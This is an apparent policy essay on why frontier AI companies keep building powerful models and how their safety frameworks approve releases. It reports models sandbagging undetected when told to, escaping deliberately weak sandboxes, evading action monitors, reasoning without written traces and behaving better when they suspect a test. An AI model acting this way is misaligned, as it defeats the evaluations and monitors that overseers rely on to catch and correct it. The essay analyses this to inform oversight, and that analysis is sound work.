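One argument for building powerful systems is that safety researchers have to study the behaviours they want to prevent, and weak models don't show those behaviours. The companies have the strong models. On this argument, people who care about safety should therefore build such models, or at least work where others build them. Amodei compared earlier attempts to study alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, and called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". OpenAI similarly argues that it learns about safety by releasing models.

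The first half of this argument is convincing, since researchers do learn more about deception from a model that can deceive. But this shows only that they need access to such a model, and a company can give access to people it doesn't employ. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. METR is Amodei's own example of the kind of evaluator he wants to embed in AI companies. Outsiders probably can't do everything, since some alignment research requires changing how a company trains its models. The argument also gives developers no reason to hurry. If researchers still have a lot to learn from current models, they could study them for a while before anyone trains the next ones, which is more or less how Amodei used the point when he called for a slower pace.

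Releasing a system to learn from mistakes works well when the company can notice and correct them, but badly when the first mistake is irreversible.

A leading company may also be able to influence governments and competitors. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially, so other companies have to compete on safety and the whole industry improves. CA23, who is mostly critical of Anthropic, partly agrees, saying that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

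There is some evidence for such influence. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei said that other developers had adopted aspects of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, and that some had added filters against help with biological weapons. Anthropic also helped craft transparency laws that passed in California and New York. But Amodei complained that US policymakers had largely rejected the chip export controls and regulation Anthropic had pushed for. He also worried that companies might drop their filters to save money, so competition could undo an improvement even after other developers had copied it.

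Leading by example also requires other developers to trust the example. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's argument that Anthropic's standards may have little effect on rivals without trust and cooperation. He thinks Anthropic distrusts its rivals too. According to 杨, when OpenAI published data on how well its models were learning to predict text, people at Anthropic were more inclined to see it as a competitive tactic than as a sincere attempt to cooperate. If Zarkesh is right, a company that believes it is uniquely responsible will find it hard to recognise responsibility in other companies, as a race to the top requires.

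### Do the benefits justify the risk?

Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. From this he infers that not building AI also does harm, because people will die whom AI could have saved. OpenAI expects AI to expand human capability and prosperity, and says the future will be safer if many people share in the technology and help build defences.

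The benefits could well be enormous, and a person with a serious illness has good reason to want them soon. But this argument compares building AI with never building it, and most critics of the companies would be content for now with a delay. A catastrophe could mean that nobody ever gets the cures that a delay would only postpone.

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of a little over 8 billion. If delaying AI by a year lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive now. That is more than the number of people who die in a year, and even very good AI would not prevent all of those deaths. If the delay lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, it would save about 8 million, and the case for speed would look much stronger. People who agree about the benefits of AI can therefore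 still disagree about speed, because they disagree about how much the delay would reduce the risk.

### China, and the trouble with stopping alone

The geopolitical argument assumes that powerful AI will give a country great military and economic power, and that authoritarian governments will build it whatever democracies do. If both are true, democracies that stop building it will end up at the mercy of autocracies, so democracies have to stay ahead. Amodei held this view in January, but he acknowledged that taking time to build AI safely is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead.

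His solution was to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment away from authoritarian countries. Democracies would then have a lead of a few years and could use some of it to build more carefully. This is a decent argument for export controls but a much weaker one for competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, because a democratic country would be ahead whichever company led. The argument also supports building only systems that people can control, since a country gains nothing from winning a race to an AI that doesn't obey it.

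Anthropic's argument against stopping alone applies to companies as well as countries. In June 2026 it conceded that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange than a joint one, but said this would mostly give the lead to whoever carried on, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic thinks a joint pause would be hard to enforce because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026) and because a company that cheats could take the lead. Companies that agreed to hold back together would also currently risk breaking antitrust law, as Benton (2026) points out in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*.

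Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to stop together. The comparison fits if each company most wants to be the only one still building, but their leaders don't say they want that. A company that really fears extinction should prefer a joint stop even to winning, and would then stop once it was confident that the others would. Game theorists call this an assurance game, which is easier to solve because the players need reliable information about one another more than they need punishments.

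It is unclear which game the companies are in, but some evidence supports the more hopeful answer. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools that could deliberately slow AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, reports that Amodei signed it, along with senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta. Signing required little of them, though, and the letter asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown. Slowing down would also put a lot of money at risk. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

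The argument shows that stopping alone would be ineffective, but not that a company should go as fast as it can until everyone agrees.

### The objection that care is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the premise that it matters much who leads. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, however well-meaning its makers. If they are right, a careful company in the model above removes almost no risk, so its participation is harmful if it speeds up the race even slightly.

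Amodei replies that doom is not inevitable and that careful choices can make the risk very small. The disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. No current experiment can settle the disagreement, because nobody has a superintelligence to test.

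Soares has also made an argument that doesn't depend on near-certain doom. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who builds it for that reason must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances" that seem to require it.

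This is a good objection to treating the race as outside companies' control. A company can't use the race as an excuse while making little effort to end it. Anthropic can answer that it has called for binding laws, embedded evaluators and international coordination. Whether that is everything in its power depends on what it has given up to get them.

### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio's research helped make modern AI possible, and he trained some of the people who now work at frontier developers. In an open letter on October 8, 2026, he asked people at these companies who put safety first to quit (Bengio 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*). He grants that they have real reasons to stay, chiefly that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts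 with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

Bengio rejects both of the usual excuses, that the United States must get to recursive self-improvement before China, and that each American company must get there before the others because only it will behave morally. He argues that neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely. He had told the UN Security Council much the same in September, saying that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and "offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

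Bengio also writes that for years he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time, because he needed to believe this to go on doing work he loved. He has no reason to look down on current staff, and his account is a warning that they may be fooling themselves too, though it doesn't prove that they are.

The argument for staying is that if safety-minded people leave, the company will be much less careful but may move just as fast. Benton says many safety researchers he knows feel caught between two bad options, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Some people have chosen to join AI companies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had led work on AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, left to help design Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy,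 going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

Bengio's advice to leave is sound if safety work mostly makes powerful models fit to sell, because a mass departure would then slow the company down. If the work mostly restrains the company, a mass departure would remove that restraint. Presumably it does some of both, and the mix differs between someone who investigates dangerous behaviour and someone who tunes a product's refusals. It also matters where people go. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. He therefore has an interest in the outcome, but he is also offering people an alternative.

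### Who agreed to the risk?

Even if a company is right about all of this, it has made the decision for everyone else. Most people who would die in a catastrophe have never worked for a frontier developer, invested in one or voted on its plans. Bengio has said that humanity has become a guinea pig in a large experiment, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026).

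Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, connects this to how the companies talk about the future. He closely compared a 2024 essay by Altman with one Amodei published within weeks of it. He found that both present AGI as historically inevitable and the companies as indispensable to a good outcome, although the companies have no formal democratic accountability. Both essays describe the poor and the sick as people AI will help, but give them no part in deciding how. Two essays are a small sample, and both companies have since publicly discussed slower development. But Amodei was still writing about inevitability in January 2026, and the idea matters here because developers who see AGI as inevitable can conclude that they don't need permission to build it.

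The developers mostly accept the principle behind the objection. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2023 that the limits on superintelligence should be decided democratically, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI said in a June 2026 report, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that no single "lab, company, or special interest group" should decide the pace of AI. Amodei wrote in September that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. These are sensible replies about the future, but they don't amount to public consent to the models that companies are training now, before the democratic decisions the developers call for.

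A defender could say that consent is too strict a standard. Nobody asked the whole world before building cars or power stations, and the people who would die from a delay in medical progress haven't agreed to the delay. But cars and power stations put a limited number of people at risk, and governments have been able to change the rules after accidents. Extinction would leave no one to change the rules, and nobody could opt out of it.

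The objection is weaker if a company does lower the total risk, since most people would presumably accept being made safer without being asked. But in the made-up example, changing one of the company's own guesses by two points is enough to change whether it protects the public or endangers it.

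## How do safety frameworks decide that a dangerous model may be released?

Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release, using safety frameworks they wrote. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

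Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework* it published in April 2025, more than a year before it had a model like Astra. The three companies follow much the same procedure, but they differ on which dangers count and when a company may make an exception.

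### From a named harm to a signature

A company first names the harms its framework covers. OpenAI tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement that might cause harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy covers known and novel kinds of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research.

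Whether a framework allows a model's release depends heavily on which harms it covers. A model that can break into many well-protected computer systems without human guidance reaches the top level of OpenAI's framework, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic still tests for this ability and restricts access to Mythos because of it.

The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must take more precautions. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it to cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher threshold if it can do the work of one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

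Next, staff and outside experts test the model. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants two scientific problems and 16 hours. In results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of 16 people on one problem and 14 of 16 on the other thought they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no submission had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how original an idea was. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have changed the company's mind.

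If a model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic automatically filters conversations, vets users who need exemptions, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model to bypass its restrictions.

Finally, the company judges the remaining risk and someone approves the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of the company's directors.

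Anthropic publishes a risk report covering the whole company every three to six months, and releases models in between. It must publish a separate analysis of a new model's risks only if it decides that the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

### Where the three frameworks differ

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, and for misalignment and AI research; Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
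| Required response | Anthropic's own planned safeguards; the stricter standard is a recommendation to the whole industry | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: sufficient safeguards during development too | A plan to reduce the risk, and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
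| Outside review | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, or if the trust asks | At OpenAI's discretion | "Where required or appropriate" |
| Exceptions | No promise to meet the stricter standard if competitors do not | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | In February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on other developers' |

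The exceptions that allow a dangerous model to be released are based on the argument that one company cannot end a race by stopping alone. Anthropic now lists what it will do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks everyone should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the second list by itself.

Anthropic scrapped its broader pledge in February but still promises to delay in some cases. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that kind of argument, it promises to delay, if necessary, to match them.

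Neither promise applies if several companies are in a close race and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but does not commit to it. This gap is worrying because companies are most tempted to skip precautions when they are in a close race with a careless competitor.

OpenAI puts more conditions on its exception. It has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions would prevent some abuse, although OpenAI would decide whether it had met them. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models make its own contribution to the risk small, the board and the trust must also approve the risk report.

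Outside reviewers have little power to stop a release. When Anthropic's policy requires a review, the reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic lets them publish their disagreements, but they have no veto. Anthropic hopes eventually to get the reviews before the board considers a report. In November 2026 OpenAI began a trial of assessors who work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

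Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, which is sensible because tests can miss a capability. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the newest version an improvement overall, particularly for its stronger security standard. But it found the new governance section thin and noted that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

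### Three ways to argue that a model is safe enough

A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause the harm in question. This is the easiest argument to check, because a model that fails at simple laboratory planning is unlikely to be able to design a weapon. The argument can still be wrong if the tests don't bring out the model's full abilities, or if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

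If the model can cause the harm, the developer can argue that safeguards would stop it. The evidence comes from people trying to jailbreak the model, steal its weights or get a harmful action past its monitors. A failed attack is only modest evidence that the safeguards work, since a more skilled or patient attacker might succeed.

For loss of control, a developer can also argue that the model would not try. This argument is about propensity, or what the model tends to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence for it: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers actively look for bad behaviour. It also explains where each one falls short. A propensity argument does little to show that a model is safe from misuse, since an obedient model would help a criminal unless its developer had trained it to refuse.

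The argument for releasing a model has to change as models improve. Anthropic's policy allows a "relatively simple" argument, based mostly on the limits of a model's abilities, as long as catastrophic sabotage is barely plausible. Once sabotage is harder to rule out, the company expects to need a mixture of restricted access, monitoring and evidence about the model's propensity for it. When AI can automate AI research, models may also have produced much of the risk analysis. Developers would then have to consider whether the models had tampered with the evidence.

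Anthropic's risk reports show this change. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and made four main claims. Two were about propensity: experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, and tests had found none. The other two were about inability: the model could not undermine those tests, and it had limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace or to carry out long tasks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) made eight claims about Mythos 5 and a second model. Only one, that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", was mainly about limited ability. Most of the rest were about whether the models were misaligned and whether safeguards would contain the harm if they were.

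In its August report, Anthropic considered it very unlikely that a model had severe, undetected misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere. If a model did, the company thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument about this danger therefore depends much more on what the model is inclined to do than on the safeguards.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if there is a 2% chance of hidden misalignment of this kind and a 60% chance that safeguards would contain it, the chance of a misaligned model that they cannot contain is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%. If the chance of hidden misalignment is 10%, that rises to 4%. Lowering these estimates would take either much stronger safeguards or much better evidence that the misalignment isn't there.

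Anthropic bases its claim about hidden misalignment on four kinds of evidence: experience with previous models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of how they behave. It judges that each kind alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining the evidence this way is reasonable if the weaknesses of each kind are unrelated. Suppose two checks would each miss a badly misaligned model 20% of the time. Both would miss it 4% of the time if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if the same trick fools both. A model that knows it is being tested might be able to fool both, and Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument. It also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get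 bigger.

Engineers in other industries use the term "safety case" for a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI therefore did not yet claim to have an argument of that standard for the model it had released earlier that month.

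### How OpenAI released a model it rated Critical

OpenAI's framework classes a model as High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and as Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. Models at both levels need sufficient safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage before release. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

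OpenAI reached its rating of GPT-6 Astra in steps. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said the company had concluded the night before that it could no longer rule out Critical abilities. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training, prompted by Astra's results and the Hugging Face incident. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and OpenAI released the model two days later. The company had known for almost four weeks before the formal rating that Astra might be Critical and had already begun this work, which makes the two-day gap less alarming.

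A Critical rating means that the model is able to do the harm, so OpenAI had to base its case for release on safeguards and on the model's propensity to do that harm. OpenAI reported that Astra was significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long sessions, and that it could become more cautious with users the company had flagged as high-risk. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which Astra operates tools. Inside the company, it isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies, monitored complete records of its work and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

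OpenAI considers propensity its main defence against misalignment, and the best figure for it came from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That is a substantial improvement, but it doesn't show that Astra is less dangerous overall, because risk depends on both how often failures happen and how much harm they do. If Astra misbehaves half as often but its greater abilities make a typical failure three times as harmful, its expected harm is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times Sol's.

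GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to evade monitors also weakens the rest of the argument. When testers instructed it to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without detection. Nobody has shown that it does this unprompted, and OpenAI found no sign that it conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But every claim that a model has *not* reached a threshold depends on capability tests, so a model that can hide its abilities casts some doubt on all such claims, including OpenAI's rating of Astra as no higher than High for biology and self-improvement.

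GPT-6.2 Astra had to meet the same Critical requirements for cybersecurity as GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models with their safeguards off and supported the Critical rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). The case for releasing them depends on how well those safeguards work.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives more detail about how the company contains models during research. OpenAI trains them in environments without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, work stops automatically, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company says its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases.

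The automatic stop is probably more valuable than the 35-second one, because an order to stop is useful only once somebody has noticed a problem. Both are much easier to check than a claim that risk is "sufficiently minimized", because an outside assessor could trigger a stop and time it.

A model's approval can also cover uses introduced later. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and that the company built "to handle everything". OpenAI said that dots use existing capabilities. Even if that is true, an always-on agent has more opportunities to do harm than a chatbot that waits for a question, so the earlier argument about safeguards may not fully apply.

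### How Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2 "low"

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. The rating covers harm the model might do by itself, such as sabotaging safety research or tampering with the training of its successors. Anthropic presented the rating as an update to its previous assessment, so much of the reasoning comes from the August risk report.

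The company and outside testers looked for cheating during training, gave the model impossible tasks, watched how it behaved when staff tried it out, and ran automated audits of its conduct. They also tested its honesty and its ability to evade oversight, and researchers examined its internal workings for signs of motives it did not express.

One test measured whether the model would leave a sandbox. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that it did so less often than before. The sandbox was deliberately weak, so that a model could get out if it chose to. Help Net Security (November 2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gave the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

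| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The large improvement came between Mythos 5 and the two newer models. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% is too small to mean much. Anthropic made the boundary unusually easy to cross, so these are not real-world rates. Using a stray password is also far less serious than causing a catastrophe.

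Even at a low rate, a model that does many tasks will probably cross a boundary at some point. If each task carried an independent 3.1% chance of a crossing, the chance of at least one would be about 27% in 10 tasks (1 − 0.969¹⁰) and about 96% in 100. At Mythos 5's rate, the chance in 10 tasks would be over 99%. Better training has made this behaviour much rarer, but companies that use thousands of agents should still expect to see it, so safeguards outside the model remain important.

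Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low" and gave Mythos 5.2 the worse rating of "low", although the newer model left the sandbox far less often. The worse rating may still be justified, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Anthropic had also already moved to "low" with Mythos 5.1 because it was less certain after the summer's incidents. The rating is therefore an overall judgement that nobody could calculate from the test results.

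Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic's internal analysis linked this suspicion to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company had barely estimated how much this changed the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz still tentatively agreed with the "low" rating. The rating seems fair for current models if "low" means a modest risk with wide uncertainty rather than a measured one.

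### Where judgement enters

The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a precise rule. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. If the company normally uses 3 times as much computing power each year and makes its methods 3 times as efficient, its effective computing power grows 9-fold a year. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one, which is an 81-fold increase rather than an 18-fold one.

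In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition is about the overall rate of progress. If AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed and the overall rate stayed constant, the company would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend might then continue rather than speed up. This is logical, but AI could be contributing enormously to research before the condition applies.

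The rule soon proved hard to apply. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz objected strongly when the company decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold. But in an amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, rather than anything it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above 2, so someone has to judge whether to treat the threshold as met.

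Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore wrote sabotage risk reports for its most capable models whether or not they had crossed it. This is a good way to handle a vague threshold, because the company does the extra work without first having to settle whether it is required.

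Words such as "low" create a similar problem. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Mythos 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. The inconsistency was a drafting error, but three months later the company changed its rating from "very low" to "low" to signal a real increase in its estimate of the risk. In the February report, the ratings ranged from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A probability range would also be uncertain, but outsiders could use it to check over time whether the company's judgements were any good.

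The companies also decide how much risk is worth taking. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept it in a position to do useful things, such as informing the world about AI and making safer practices practical. The assessment therefore relies on the company's argument for being at the frontier. Someone who doubts that Anthropic's presence there makes the world safer could accept all of its test results and still reject the conclusion.

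Anthropic has some checks on this self-assessment. It shows unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously, and commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. But the annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. For the August report, Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment of misalignment risk. A capable model may well find errors that people miss, but Claude's review is less trustworthy because the assessment concerns its own risk.

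Mowshowitz described most of these threshold decisions as "a function of vibes" and said they usually turn out well. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* identifies flexibility as the basic design principle of Anthropic's policy. Flexibility is useful because fixed tests go out of date quickly, and in 2024 Anthropic dropped its predefined evaluations partly because they could miss new risks. But a flexible policy restrains a company less when it badly wants to release a model, because the people who want the release can also decide what the policy requires.

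## Can both claims be true at once?

A developer can consistently say that AI may cause a catastrophe and that its own latest model is safe enough to release. The danger might lie in future models, models without safeguards, or the combined risk from the whole industry. But each of these positions commits the developer to act in certain ways, which is harder than stating the position.

### Safe now, perhaps not later

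The simplest consistent position is that today's models are safe enough and later ones may not be. OpenAI took roughly this position in September 2026. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) quotes the company's warning about full-speed scaling. The words "for much longer" in that warning suggest that OpenAI still thought full speed was responsible that month but expected this to change fairly soon.

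A developer that believes today's models can be controlled but future ones may be dangerous has to check each new model before its own staff use it, because new models arrive every couple of months. It should also be able to describe a model that it would refuse to release. Otherwise, it can always claim that the danger lies in the next model.

The position may also require a company to slow down before anything goes wrong. If models will need better safeguards in six months and those safeguards will take a year to build, the company has to slow down now, even though its current model is fine. Amodei's September argument for pacing the frontier has roughly this form, so it does not conflict with Anthropic's view that its current models pose a low risk.

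### Acceptable with safeguards

A developer might think that AI is dangerous without safeguards but acceptable with them. No single safeguard has to be perfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares layers of protection to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together can greatly reduce infections even though none works every time.

This position commits a developer to keeping the safeguards on, including in its own laboratory. The hacking incidents of July 2026 happened during tests in which people had disabled some of the safeguards. The developer must also protect the model's weights from anyone who could remove the safeguards, and replace any safeguard that stops working.

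Monitoring may be starting to fail. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

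AI monitors typically read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, so they have less to read when a model can solve hard problems without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out its reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems any earlier model had solved this way. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

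AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, while earlier models all stayed below 15%. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its test runs. If it refused about as often in the weakest sandbox as elsewhere, it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 45%). The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated steps.

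These results show that a monitor can become less effective without anyone changing it, because the models it watches have improved. A developer that relies on monitoring therefore needs new evidence for each new model. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself. The results do not show that the released Mythos 5.2 would escape, since AISI told the model to try and tested it with its safeguards off.

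### Small for each model, large for the industry

The risk from each model can be small while the total is large. If each of *n* releases has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each release has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of *n* releases causes one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 30 releases with a risk of 0.1% each, that is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. At 1% each, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Three companies would reach 30 releases with ten models each.

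The same formula can be used to calculate the risk per release from the total risk. It shows that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade can be consistent with Anthropic's "low" ratings. If 30 equally risky releases produced a total risk of 10%, each would carry a risk of about 0.35%. With 300 releases, it would be about 0.035%. Someone can therefore honestly call every release low-risk and still think the overall odds are terrible.

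Independence means that the outcome of one release does not change the odds for any other, which is unlikely to be true. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI, applies the same formula to the separate parts of one AI system as a "naive" starting point. It notes that developers who caught a system competently trying to steal its own weights would probably increase their scrutiny of similar systems. A failed attempt could therefore make later ones less likely to succeed.

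Models can also share flaws. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI, lists jailbreaks that work on many models and poisoned data that could compromise training at every developer. Shared flaws make the chance of at least one catastrophe smaller. If all 30 models rely on the same assumption, which has a 1% chance of being wrong, and they all fail if it is, the total risk is 1%, compared with 26% if each model had an independent 1% chance of failing. But a shared failure would be much worse, because no unaffected models would be left to help with the defence.

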